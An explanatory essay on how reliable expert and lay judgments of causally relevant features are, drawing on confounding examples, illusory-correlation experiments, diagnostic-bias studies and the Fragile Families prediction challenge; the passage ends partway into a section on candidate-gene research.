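# How reliable are human judgments of which features are causally relevant?

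## What it means for a feature to matter, and how a judgment of it can be tested

A judgment of causal relevance is a belief that some measurable property of a case (a feature, or cue) affects the case's outcome. Doctors act on such beliefs when they choose which symptoms to ask about, and engineers do so when they choose which columns of a table to train a program on. Psychologists, epidemiologists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have tried to find out how often these beliefs are right.

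The psychologist Robyn Dawes set out the optimistic view in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). After reviewing 25 years of studies that compared expert predictions with simple formulas, Dawes concluded that people "are good at picking out the right predictor variables" but bad at integrating the information in them. In an earlier article, Dawes and Corrigan wrote more bluntly that a forecaster needs only to choose the right variables and then "know how to add". On this view, people should choose the variables and leave the adding to a machine.

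Anyone who tells a learner what to attend to relies on people's ability to pick the relevant features. Better weighting can't recover a cue that nobody recorded, and a program instructed to ignore a useful cue will perform worse as a result. Proposals to supervise AI systems by approving or removing the human-readable concepts inside them rest on the same assumption.

Dawes's evidence is much more about how well people combine features than about how well they choose them. The best evidence that they choose well came from a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression combined them. So the doctors had coded some useful features, but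 Dawes reports no comparison with the features they left out, so we can't tell whether they chose the best ones. The study also doesn't show whether the features affected survival, because a feature of a biopsy can predict death without causing it.

### Predicting, causing and using

Saying that a feature matters can mean that it predicts the outcome, that it causes the outcome, or that someone judging the outcome uses it. For example, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019) point out in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* that a prior hospital stay may help predict which patients with heart failure will die, but nobody would try to save patients by not admitting them. Whether a given cardiologist takes the earlier stay into account is a separate question.

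*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes claims that a feature matters precise by defining when each kind of claim is false. A feature X has no causal relevance to an outcome Y if intervening to set the value of X does not change the probabilities of Y, so that P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every x. A judge, whether a person or a program, does not use X if changing X alone never changes the judge's answer. For prediction, X can be unimportant in three senses: it carries no information about Y by itself, it carries none beyond what the other features provide, or removing it does not change the lowest achievable error. The paper gives conditions under which these definitions are equivalent and counterexamples in which they differ.

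Standard software prints "importance" scores for a model's features, and readers can easily mistake the top-ranked features for causes. According to *xplainfi* (2026), which documents one such package, the scores measure how much prediction relies on a feature when that feature is scrambled or removed in a particular way. They do not imply a causal effect, and a feature's score can change when other features overlap with it.

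### Stained fingers

In an invented town of 10,000 people, 3,000 smoke. Tar has stained the fingers of 80% of the smokers, and 10% of the nonsmokers have stains from another source. The stains have no effect on the lungs. Lung disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers.

| Group | People | Cases of lung disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with stains | 2,400 | 240 | 10% |
| Smokers without stains | 600 | 60 | 10% |
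| Non-smokers with stains | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Non-smokers without stains | 6,300 | 63 | 1% |

Of the 3,100 people with stains, 247 are ill, or about 8%. Of the 6,900 without, 123 are ill, or about 1.8%. A doctor who could see only patients' hands would be right to judge those with stains more than four times as likely to be ill. But among smokers, and likewise among non-smokers, people with stains are no more likely to be ill than people without them.

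If the town scrubbed every hand clean, the same 370 people would still fall ill. *What is "Cause" Anyway?*, a set of tutorial slides, uses p(lung cancer | yellow fingers) for the chance of lung cancer in someone whose fingers are found to be yellow, and p(lung cancer | set(yellow fingers)) for the chance after somebody has made them yellow. In the invented town, the chance of lung disease is 8% in the first case and 3.7% in the second, the same as after scrubbing.

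In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Here, one arrow runs from smoking to stains and another from smoking to disease, with none between stains and disease. Smoking is the confounder, a common cause that makes stains and disease occur together although neither causes the other. In *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, Fox, Arah and colleagues explain that people must draw the diagram from the best knowledge they have, since the data do not supply it, and that only then do its rules determine what to adjust for. They imagine a team that wants to know whether red meat causes bowel cancer and cannot agree whether to adjust for body mass index. If eating meat raises body mass, and body mass raises the risk, then adjusting for it removes part of the effect the team wants to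 measure.

Stains are a spurious feature because they accompany disease in this town without causing or defining it, and the link can fail elsewhere. They are also a proxy for smoking, so if the clinic's records leave smoking out, a doctor who ignores stains loses information. Which label comes to mind probably depends on whether the speaker wants to predict disease or prevent it.

People also use "spurious" more loosely than that. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, observe that language researchers have applied the word to any feature that experts think a model should not rely on. One example is a director's name in a film review, which a model can safely ignore because it has no effect on whether the review is favourable. Another is the word "not", which does have an effect, but one that depends on the words around it. Such features are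 necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, and when Joshi and colleagues removed them from a model's internal representation, the model did significantly worse. A supervisor who rejected "not" as spurious would therefore be misjudging its relevance in a way that harms the model's performance.

Suppose a statistician builds a rule from 8,000 of the townspeople and keeps the other 2,000 back as held-out data. A rule based on stains will do well on the held-out data, since those people live in the same town and have the same habits. The statistician then applies the rule in a second town, where smoking and lung disease are just as common but only 10% of smokers have stained fingers, while 80% of non-smokers have brown hands from shelling walnuts for a living. This is a distribution shift, a change between the data used to build the rule and the data it is later applied to. People with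 stains now have a disease rate of about 1.5%, and people without them have a rate of about 6.9%. The rule therefore predicts more disease in the group that has less, while a rule based on smoking would work as before.

In real data, stained fingers can predict death even among smokers, because some smoke more than others. John, Louis and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco Stained Fingers and Its Association with Death and Hospital Admission*, followed 73 smokers with stained fingers and 70 without for a median of five and a half years. In the stained group 43 died, compared with 26 in the other, a hazard ratio of 1.6 (the death rate at any moment was 1.6 times as high). The stained group had smoked more, and 53% of them drank harmfully, compared with 26% of the others. After adjustment for smoking, drinking, cancer and a few other factors, the ratio fell to 0.8, with an interval from 0.4 to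 1.4, which is consistent with an effect in either direction. Stains still predicted readmission to hospital after the same adjustment, with a ratio of 1.6. Washing off the stains is unlikely to keep people out of hospital, and John and colleagues suspect that the link is due to frailty, which they had not measured.

### Scoring a judgment

Held-out prediction is the easiest test to apply, and the studies that Dawes reviewed used tests of this kind. Hernán and colleagues note that once somebody has chosen the inputs, the outcome and the data, an algorithm can find the mapping and measure its accuracy. A researcher can build one rule from the cues that an expert picked and another from the cues that the expert left out, and see which predicts better. This comparison doesn't show which cues are causes, since the stains can predict disease without causing it. The result also depends on what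 else is in the records (the stains add nothing if smoking is recorded) and on how the researcher counts errors. No group in the invented town has a disease rate close to one half, so the best rule that must answer yes or no is to answer "no" for everybody, which is right 96.3% of the time. Deleting smoking from the records doesn't change that accuracy, so smoking is counted as irrelevant even though it is the one real cause in the example. It would count as relevant under a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

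Prediction after a distribution shift might reveal causes without an experiment. If the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same while other things change, features that belong to the mechanism should keep predicting the outcome when other features fail. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 prediction tasks, from diabetes to voting. For each task, they consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, then chose the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also drew up a wider list that included arguable causes. On all 16 tasks, a model using only the near-certain causes predicted no better in the new population than a model using every available feature. The near-certain lists were sometimes very short (5 of 7,491 features for deaths in hospital), which put those models at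 a disadvantage, but models using the wider lists did not beat the full set either.

That result weakens the hope that expert knowledge of causes will make a model robust, but it does not show that the experts misjudged the causes. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks and found that the links between the outcome and many of the non-causal features had hardly changed from one population to the next, so those features remained useful for prediction. The links between the outcome and several features on the causal lists had changed a great deal. Those links should be stable if the lists capture the true and complete mechanism, so Machlanski and colleagues suggest that either some labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. In their own simulation, relying on the causal feature gave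 worse predictions when the non-causal links held and better ones when those links changed sign, as in the walnut town.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) emphasize unmeasured confounders. When a hidden common cause varies between places, non-causal features can improve prediction by standing in for it, as stains do for unrecorded smoking. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. (2024) derive conditions that a shift must meet to test for causal features, including that the spurious links reverse or become much noisier. A shift test therefore shows whether a feature remained predictive under that particular shift. A feature can pass because it is a cause or because the shift did not disturb its link to the outcome.

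A randomised experiment measures causal effects directly. If the town drew lots to decide which half had their hands dyed and which half had them scrubbed, the disease rate would be about 3.7% in both groups. Hernán and colleagues stress that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect even when the researcher knows nothing about the causal structure. But an average can hide opposite effects in different people, and for many questions an experiment is impossible or unethical, as it would be to assign teenagers to smoke.

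Without randomisation, a causal estimate can't be checked against known answers the way a prediction can. Hernán and colleagues argue that no measure computed from the data alone can give the accuracy of a causal estimate, even if every measurement is perfect. For example, among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. A program that adjusts for birthweight because it is associated with both smoking and death may wrongly suggest that smoking protects babies. Recognising the error requires knowing from outside the data that smoking itself lowers birthweight. This makes it hard to test human judgments of causal relevance against data, because the knowledge needed to correct the analysis is the same human judgment being tested.

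Researchers can partly address the problem by checking an effect that they already know to be zero. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. In the usual framework for detecting bias, as Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the control must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome under study and must be open to the same biases. Harrison, Munafò and colleagues (2020) cite an example in *Examining the effect of smoking on suicidal ideation and attempts*. Smokers are more likely than others to die by suicide, and researchers have proposed several biological explanations, but an earlier analysis had found that smoking predicted being murdered just as well. Smoking is unlikely to cause someone to be murdered, so something else about smokers' lives probably accounts for at least part of both links. Harrison and colleagues' own genetic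 analyses gave no clear evidence that smoking causes suicidal thoughts or attempts.

Negative controls can mislead. According to *Negative controls*, a discussion of the method's caveats, a false association may come from measurement error rather than confounding, and two opposite biases may cancel, producing a falsely reassuring result of zero. To test a human judge with this method, a researcher presents a cue that cannot matter and checks whether the judge endorses it. This can detect false alarms, but not a judge's failure to notice a real cause.

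Often the only available test of a judgment is whether other judges agree with it. If two experts make contradictory claims about a cue, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because people who trained on the same cases and read the same textbooks will share their mistakes. Every doctor in the first town could honestly report that stained patients fall ill more often, and they would all be wrong if they took the stains for a cause. Consistency within one judge is no better a guide. Dawes found that perfectly consistent formulas that imitated a judge predicted about as well as formulas with random weights. Fox, Arah and colleagues describe how a scientific team can settle a disagreement by drawing the rival diagrams and seeing which one the consensus favours, but the arrows in that diagram are still assumptions. Hernán and colleagues recall that a generation of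 medical researchers and clinicians believed that hormone therapy after menopause reduced the risk of heart disease, based on analyses that had neglected basic causal considerations.

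## How people come to believe that a cue matters

Most beliefs about cues begin with cases. A doctor sees some patients who have a sign and some who lack it, learns what became of them, and forms an impression of whether the sign and the disease go together. Psychologists compare such impressions with a quantity called the contingency, or ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome given cue) − P(outcome given no cue)

It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the outcome is equally common with and without the cue. Suppose a clinic has records of 150 patients.

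| | Ill | Not ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Sign absent | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Here ΔP is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so the sign is useless for prediction. But the staff have seen 80 patients with the sign fall ill, and they notice those cases. To see that the sign is useless, they would have to remember the other three groups and compare two proportions. A rarer sign might appear in 10 patients, of whom 5 fall ill, while 10 of the 100 patients without it fall ill. That sign has a ΔP of 0.4, but anyone who judged by the number of patients who had the sign and fell ill would choose the first sign, because it has 80 such cases and the rarer sign has only five.

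People seem to estimate the link between two events largely from the cases where both occurred, according to research that Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2021) review in *Illusory Correlation*. Such cases fit expectations and are easier to remember than events that fail to happen. In one survey they cite, 49.4% of college students believed that strange events are linked to the full moon, although a meta-analysis of 37 studies found no such link.

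Even a perfect record of how often a cue and an outcome occur together would not reveal causes, since the harmless finger stains in the invented town have a ΔP of about 6 percentage points for lung disease. Most experiments on illusory correlation test whether people can detect an association, so they measure judgments about prediction rather than causation.

People often lack the cases they need for the comparison. In *Errors/Biases in Clinical* (2021), a practitioner readily recalls patients with schizophrenia who had neglectful childhoods, but cannot recall people who had such childhoods and stayed well, because they never came to the practice. In *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, the psychologist Dale Griffin borrows the example of a school disciplinary officer who is convinced that the school is full of drug users. The officer may accurately recall the students seen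 in the office, but that memory leaves out students who were never sent there.

Researchers can get a contingency wrong too. Basketball fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Griffin presents this "hot hand" as an illusion, because an analysis from the 1980s had found no more streaks than chance would produce. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) identified a flaw in the method of that analysis. In a short series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads among tosses that follow a head is, on average, below one half, so a player who matches a benchmark of one half is streaky. After Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the original data on university players did show streaks.

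### Drawings, inkblots and handwriting

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws human figures and a clinician infers the patient's personality from them. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists which features of the drawings went with which symptoms. As Watts and colleagues recount, 91% said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had tested these links and found no evidence for them.

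The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of others or worried about his manliness. They paired the statements with the drawings so that no feature was correlated with any symptom. The students reported seeing the same links as the clinicians. They had no clinical experience, so they had probably relied on everyday associations, such as the one between staring eyes and suspicion. According to *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000), the effect was just as strong when students inspected the drawings on three consecutive days, or for as long as they liked.

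The Chapmans' 1969 paper, *Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs*, examined the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. Clinicians then used the test to detect homosexuality, which psychiatry classed as a disorder. Most clinicians surveyed named responses that seem to fit the stereotype, such as seeing feminine clothing, and students again reported a link between these responses and homosexuality in materials where the true correlation was zero. Earlier research had supported a couple of less obvious responses as signs, but few clinicians mentioned them. Tversky and Kahneman, reviewing the Chapmans' work in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), noted that the illusion persisted even when the true correlation was negative, and that it kept people from detecting real relationships.

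King and Koehler measured this more closely with handwriting, which some employers have used to judge job applicants. They gave 78 students a casebook of 40 handwriting samples, each paired at random with a made-up personality profile, and warned them that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing. After 15 minutes with the casebook, the students rated how strongly each feature went with each trait. A separate group, who knew nothing about handwriting analysis, rated how similar in meaning the words for the features and traits were, such as "fast" and "impulsive".

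Similarity of meaning explained 47% of the variation in the average ratings, and the small chance correlations in the casebook explained almost none. The casebook had two versions, one with every personality score reversed. Ratings from the two versions correlated at 0.83, although they should have been unrelated or opposed if the students had followed the data.

The students may have felt obliged to report something and guessed when they saw no pattern. King and Koehler therefore ran a second experiment with 58 students and built in correlations of 0.95 or more, half in the direction that graphologists claim and half in the opposite direction. On a scale where 4 meant the strongest possible link in the direction of the data, students gave an average of 2.03 when large handwriting went with egotism and 0.45 when it went just as closely with modesty. When fast writers were almost always cautious,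 students reported the opposite, that they were impulsive (−1.55). Average ratings for the other correlations that contradicted graphologists' claims were between −0.21 and 0.55, so students barely noticed these near-perfect correlations.

Training did not stop people from seeing false links in a study of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire whose scales have names such as "Depression". Watts and colleagues report that Dowling and Graham (1976) paired scale names with ten descriptions of behaviour so that no description appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates saw false links for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the test saw false links for nine.

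These experiments were short, and most of the participants were students with little at stake, but they explain how experts can agree on a worthless cue. In research that King and Koehler cite, the average correlation between people's interpretations of the same handwriting features was 0.42 among graphologists and 0.30 among people with no training, though neither group could predict much. Their agreement probably came from a shared language. So when a supervisor chooses cues for a learning system, a cue's plausibility and the remembered cases that support it are not independent evidence, because plausibility affects which cases people notice.

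### Causal illusions

People can see an illusory correlation without believing that one thing causes the other, but they often infer a cause too. In later experiments, participants typically see the records of invented patients, some of whom took a medicine, and rate how well it works. The researchers set ΔP to zero, so the medicine does nothing. Participants still tend to rate it as effective, and more so when most patients recover anyway. In the clinic's table, the sign would be equally useless if 20 of the 100 patients with it and 10 of the 50 without it fell ill, but there would be only 20 coincidences to notice instead of 80. A useless remedy is therefore more likely to seem effective for a cold than for a disease that rarely improves.

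In Alloy and Abramson's *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), students chose on each trial whether to press a button and then judged how much control they had over a light. When the light came on in 75% of trials whether or not they pressed, students who were not depressed thought they had considerable control. They were much more accurate when it came on in 25%. The students could have tested the button by leaving it alone, but a person who wants the light on has little reason to. The more often people act, the fewer cases they see of what happens when they don't. Similarly, a doctor who gives a favourite treatment to every patient has no untreated patients to compare them with.

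Strong feelings about a cue can also distort people's estimates of how often an outcome follows it. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook (1989), as described by Watts and colleagues, showed women slides of snakes or spiders and slides of mushrooms and flowers. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each kind of slide equally often. Women with a strong fear of the animals overestimated how often a shock followed the animal slides.

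There is less evidence on how to prevent such errors. Telling people about a bias and asking them to avoid it has mostly failed for hindsight bias, and Watts and colleagues knew of no comparable test for illusory correlation. No experiment had tested a proposal to teach people to consider base rates (how common each event is overall) either. Watts and colleagues do cite Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo (2011), who found that the illusion shrinks when people understand the conditions in which they tend to err. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues tried such a lesson in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (2013), teaching school students to ask what happens when the supposed cause is absent. The students then gave an ineffective medicine lower ratings than untrained students did. That is encouraging, but a test soon after a lesson can't show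 whether people keep up the habit at work, where they have to look for the cases without the cause themselves.

### When one diagnosis is already ahead

In the examples so far, people saw the cue and the outcome clearly but misjudged how they were related. A doctor with a diagnosis in mind may also misread the cue itself. In a 2012 study, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues found that family physicians interpreted new information in a way that favored the leading diagnosis over its rival. The physicians used a single rating scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other, so the study couldn't distinguish inflated support for the leading diagnosis from reduced support for its rival. In *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2014), Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer repeated the method with a separate scale for each diagnosis.

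In the first study, 96 UK physicians read about three patients. One, for example, had chest pain that could come from the heart or from the muscles and bones. Each case opened with three cues that strongly favoured one of the two diagnoses, chosen at random. Four neutral cues followed, each supporting both diagnoses equally. A control group of 43 physicians rated the same cues in scrambled order, each as if it belonged to a new patient, so that they would not come to favour one diagnosis.

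Physicians who already had a leading diagnosis in mind did, on average, distort their reading of new cues, mostly by underrating the cues' support for the rival diagnosis. They rated that support 0.89 points lower than the controls did on an 11-point scale. They rated support for the leading diagnosis only 0.20 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. In a second study, which compared 85 physicians with their own ratings a month apart, the corresponding differences were 0.82 and 0.09 points. Individual physicians varied. In the first study, 17 reliably did more to overrate support for the leading diagnosis, and 31 did more to underrate support for the rival.

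The more likely physicians thought the leading diagnosis was, the more they distorted the next cue. In principle, this could entrench a mistaken first impression, because each distorted cue strengthens the belief that distorts the next one. However, the effect was modest. In the first study, distortion explained 8% to 13% of the variation in physicians' final estimates beyond what their initial estimates explained.

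In the last case, Nurek and colleagues added three cues that supported the other diagnosis as strongly as the opening cues had supported the first. After seeing them, 54% of the physicians favoured the other diagnosis, while about a third still favoured the one they had been steered towards. All the physicians had seen the same items for that patient, and a random draw had decided which set came first, so the two groups should have been about equal if order had no effect. The later cues carried more weight overall, and distortion did not stop most physicians from changing their minds.

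Nurek and colleagues tested whether physicians read a cue consistently. Their result means that an expert's opinion of a cue partly depends on what else the expert has just seen. Someone who asks experts to rate features for a model would therefore do better to present the features without a worked case in which the answer already seems clear. The study did not compare the physicians' readings with patients' true diagnoses, and its result does not concern causes.

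### Acting on the world and hearing the result

People identify causes better when they can intervene than when they can only watch. If two lights always come on together, the first may switch on the second, the second may switch on the first, or a hidden switch may control both. Someone who can turn on the first light by hand and watch the second can rule out some of these possibilities. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues tested people on such puzzles in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003). Participants could tell rival causal structures apart to some degree by watching alone, and they improved substantially once they could intervene and see the effects.

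Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, investigated why intervening improves causal learning. Participants learned about a causal chain either by watching or by intervening, and those who intervened chose the right model more often. Timing explained the gap, because people took whatever changed after their own action to be its effect. Differences in the information available to the two groups did not explain it. The rule people used is sensible when effects follow quickly and little else is happening, but it is much less useful to a doctor whose treatment takes ten years to work, or whose patients would have recovered within the week anyway.

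Intervening on a cue protects people from confounding, because they set its value themselves, but they still have to try both values and keep count of the outcomes for each. The students in Alloy and Abramson's button experiment controlled the supposed cause completely and still misjudged its effect when the outcome was common.

For people who can only observe, the quality of the feedback matters most. Griffin reports that members of almost every profession are more confident in their predictions than their performance justifies, except weather forecasters and horse-racing handicappers, who receive repeated, objective feedback. In other professions, people may learn little even from a clear result. In one study Griffin describes, physicians who knew a patient's true disease judged that the symptoms had strongly indicated it, while physicians who did not know were quite uncertain. A doctor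 who feels that the answer was obvious all along has no reason to revise a belief about the symptoms. Feedback can also keep influencing people's beliefs after they learn it was false. Researchers told people at random that they were good or bad at a task, and those people went on believing it after learning that the scores were invented.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied biases, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, agreed that such intuition deserves trust only if two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through long practice and prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is no guide to whether a judgment is right.

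Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since the atmosphere has regularities and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Chess masters do too, as do experienced firefighters and nurses in many of the situations they face daily. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition, however long they practise. In medicine, it depends on the task. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions quickly, with radiologists, who learn little about the diseases they miss. The psychologists who read character from drawings had neither valid cues nor feedback that could have shown them their cues were invalid. Machine-learning engineers can get fast feedback about which features improve a model's accuracy on held-out data, but not about which features are causes.

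The two conditions are about prediction, and a judge can meet both while being wrong about causes. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was good at telling which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue. The predictions usually came true because the physician did not wash between patients and was giving them the disease.

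## Choosing which variables to include

In the experiments on illusory correlation, people judged one cue at a time. Someone designing a questionnaire or a training set must choose among hundreds or thousands of cues, and can err by including one that predicts nothing or leaving out one that predicts a lot. Most of the evidence behind Dawes's claim that experts know what to look for covers only the variables they chose, not the ones they rejected.

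In one of Dawes's examples, a physician asked whether a simple formula could predict how happy a couple was, and Dawes proposed subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. A study of 42 couples had already recorded both. Of the 30 couples who said they were happily married, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The two variables were clearly a sensible choice for prediction, but nobody compared them with others, and unhappiness may cause arguments as much as the reverse. In a later study in Texas, the correlation between the formula and happiness reached 0.81, perhaps because participants rated their marriages after keeping the records, and the records influenced their ratings. One participant, for example, decided to divorce when she realised how often she fought.

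In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, the features that doctors coded from biopsies predicted survival, although the doctors' overall ratings did not. Predicting length of survival is a harder test than predicting another opinion. Later, Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982), in *Hodgkin's Disease*, assessed many tissue and clinical features in 659 patients at Stanford. Several tissue features were correlated with how long patients stayed free of relapse, but when all the features were analysed together, only three tissue features remained significant, and age, the stage of the disease and the treatment were more important. The patients and the outcome were different from Einhorn's, but the result suggests that pathologists who choose informative features from a slide may still miss more informative variables elsewhere in the record.

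### Four variables against thirteen thousand

The Fragile Families Challenge made it possible to compare chosen variables with rejected ones on a large scale. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict what would happen to the same families. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. The dataset had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The sources included interviews with parents, teachers and the children, vocabulary tests, and interviewers' observations of the home.

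The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average, the child's "grit" (self-reported perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. They received the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the final predictions on held-out families with this measure:

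R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a family's true outcome, ŷ is the team's prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and a score of 0 means they were no more accurate than guessing that average for every family.

The best submissions scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grade point average, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 means the squared errors are a fifth smaller than those from guessing the average, so the typical error is only about a tenth smaller.

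For comparison, the organisers ran an ordinary regression on four variables chosen by one expert in the field. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best submissions were only slightly better than this regression, and many were worse.

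In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik expressed surprise that so much information about the children added so little to what four variables could predict. Salganik had also hoped that the teams would find important predictors that researchers had neglected, but none had clearly emerged. This supports the experts' judgment, because 160 teams with modern software would probably have found any strong predictor in the data that the experts had overlooked.

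But the best possible score was near 0.05, so a poor choice of variables and an excellent one would have produced similar results. It also takes little expertise to guess that families in hardship when the child is nine are more likely to be in hardship six years later. The comparison would be a better test of expertise if a layperson had also chosen four variables.

Experts could be right about causes and still get these low scores. In the invented town with the stained fingers, smoking multiplies the risk of lung disease by ten, but a model given each person's true smoking status has an R² of just under 0.05, because most smokers stay well and some non-smokers fall ill. Salganik and colleagues accept that researchers could understand what causes an outcome without being able to predict it for individuals. They also raise the possibility that researchers understand these lives poorly, despite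 having published more than 750 articles using the same data.

### Asking a hundred experts

One of the competing teams tested human selection more directly. In *Humans in the Loop*, Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019) invited all 786 researchers who had published work on the Fragile Families data to say what predicts the six outcomes, and 104 took part. The team put the same questions to about 700 laypeople recruited online. Each participant saw two possible predictors at a time, such as household income and the child's birth weight, and picked the better one. Participants could also add their own ideas for others to vote on, and the list grew from 27 ideas to 68. The team matched these by hand to 271 variables in the data. Each idea's score was the percentage of its pairings in which participants picked it.

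Filippova and colleagues used these judgments in two ways. The first was to keep the 271 variables and discard the rest before fitting a model. The second was to use the scores as hints. Their models were regularised regressions, which choose a coefficient b for each variable so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × Σ (sⱼ × size of bⱼ)

The second term penalizes large coefficients, which stops the model from giving weight to a variable because of a few coincidences in the training data. This is a serious danger with 13,000 variables and a few thousand families. Normally s is 1 for every variable. Filippova and colleagues set it to 1 − score/100, so the variables for an idea that won 70% of its match-ups had a penalty factor of 0.3 and could enter the model on weaker evidence. A variable that nobody had mentioned kept the full penalty, but it could still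 enter the model if the data supported it strongly enough.

Discarding variables made predictions worse, which was the clearest result in the paper. The table compares two of the team's models. Both replaced missing values with the variable's average and ignored the scores. The errors are mean squared errors on held-out families.

| Outcome | Error with all variables | Error with the 271 chosen variables | Increase |
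|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.0199 | 0.0227 | 14% |
| Job training | 0.1770 | 0.1837 | 3.8% |
| Grade point average | 0.3518 | 0.3635 | 3.3% |
| Grit | 0.2457 | 0.2503 | 1.9% |
| Eviction | 0.0542 | 0.0550 | 1.4% |
| Layoff | 0.1647 | 0.1648 | less than 0.1% |

The best models of material hardship had reduced the error by only about a fifth, so the 14% increase in error from restricting the model to the chosen variables removed roughly half of that gain.

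The list of 68 ideas suggests why. It includes household income, welfare, savings accounts, the number of books in the home and the father's interest in sports, but not earlier material hardship, eviction or school marks. The expert who chose four variables for the organisers had used the earlier value of the outcome, or something close to it, every time. Hundreds of people could have added it to the survey but didn't, perhaps because it seemed too obvious or didn't seem to explain anything. In its invitation, the team asked researchers for causes of the outcomes, but on screen it asked which variable was the better predictor. Someone thinking about causes would name low income before last year's unpaid bills, although the unpaid bills may predict better.

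Some of the loss may also have come from how the team chose variables to represent the broad ideas that participants voted on. The team used a single question from a teacher's questionnaire for "neighborhood crime" and a vocabulary test for "child's IQ", so a good idea could fail because of a poor proxy. However, the Fragile Families staff had built about 600 summary variables to capture what social scientists consider meaningful, and models restricted to those did no better overall than models restricted to the 271.

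The hints did much less harm, but they did not clearly help. On average, models without scores reduced the error by 5.39% compared with predicting the mean, models with the experts' scores by 5.29%, and models with the laypeople's scores by 5.25%. Filippova and colleagues had expected the experts to know more than the laypeople, but a difference of 0.04 percentage points is no evidence that they did.

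The experts' judgments look better when the models are ranked by median error across the outcomes. On that measure, the best approach kept all the variables and used the experts' scores. Filippova and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to one outcome, layoffs, which the model without scores predicted badly. But only four experts voted on layoffs, and they cast 32 votes in total, which is too few to rank 68 ideas. The improvement on layoffs probably came more from the lighter penalty on a few hundred reasonable variables than from how the experts ranked them.

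Roberts (2019), in *Friend Request Pending*, had more success with manual selection. Roberts first fitted 124 models of grade point average with fully automatic methods, then read the study's codebooks and the research on student success, and picked 3,694 variables that seemed likely to predict achievement. Refitting the ten best models with these variables improved most of them, but not the best one. Roberts kept more than a quarter of the variables, whereas Filippova and colleagues kept about 2%, so Roberts's selection mostly removed variables that looked irrelevant and didn't require identifying the few that mattered. Removing such variables may help a model that handles irrelevant variables badly, but not one that already ignores them.

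### Genes chosen for good reasons

Psychiatric genetics offers a test in which relevant variables were known to exist, because depression is partly heritable and some genetic variants must therefore be associated with it. When reading large numbers of variants was still expensive, researchers focused on "candidate genes", chosen for their known biology. Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, so the gene for that protein was an obvious candidate. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied 847 New Zealanders and found that those with one version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Many more studies of this gene and others followed.

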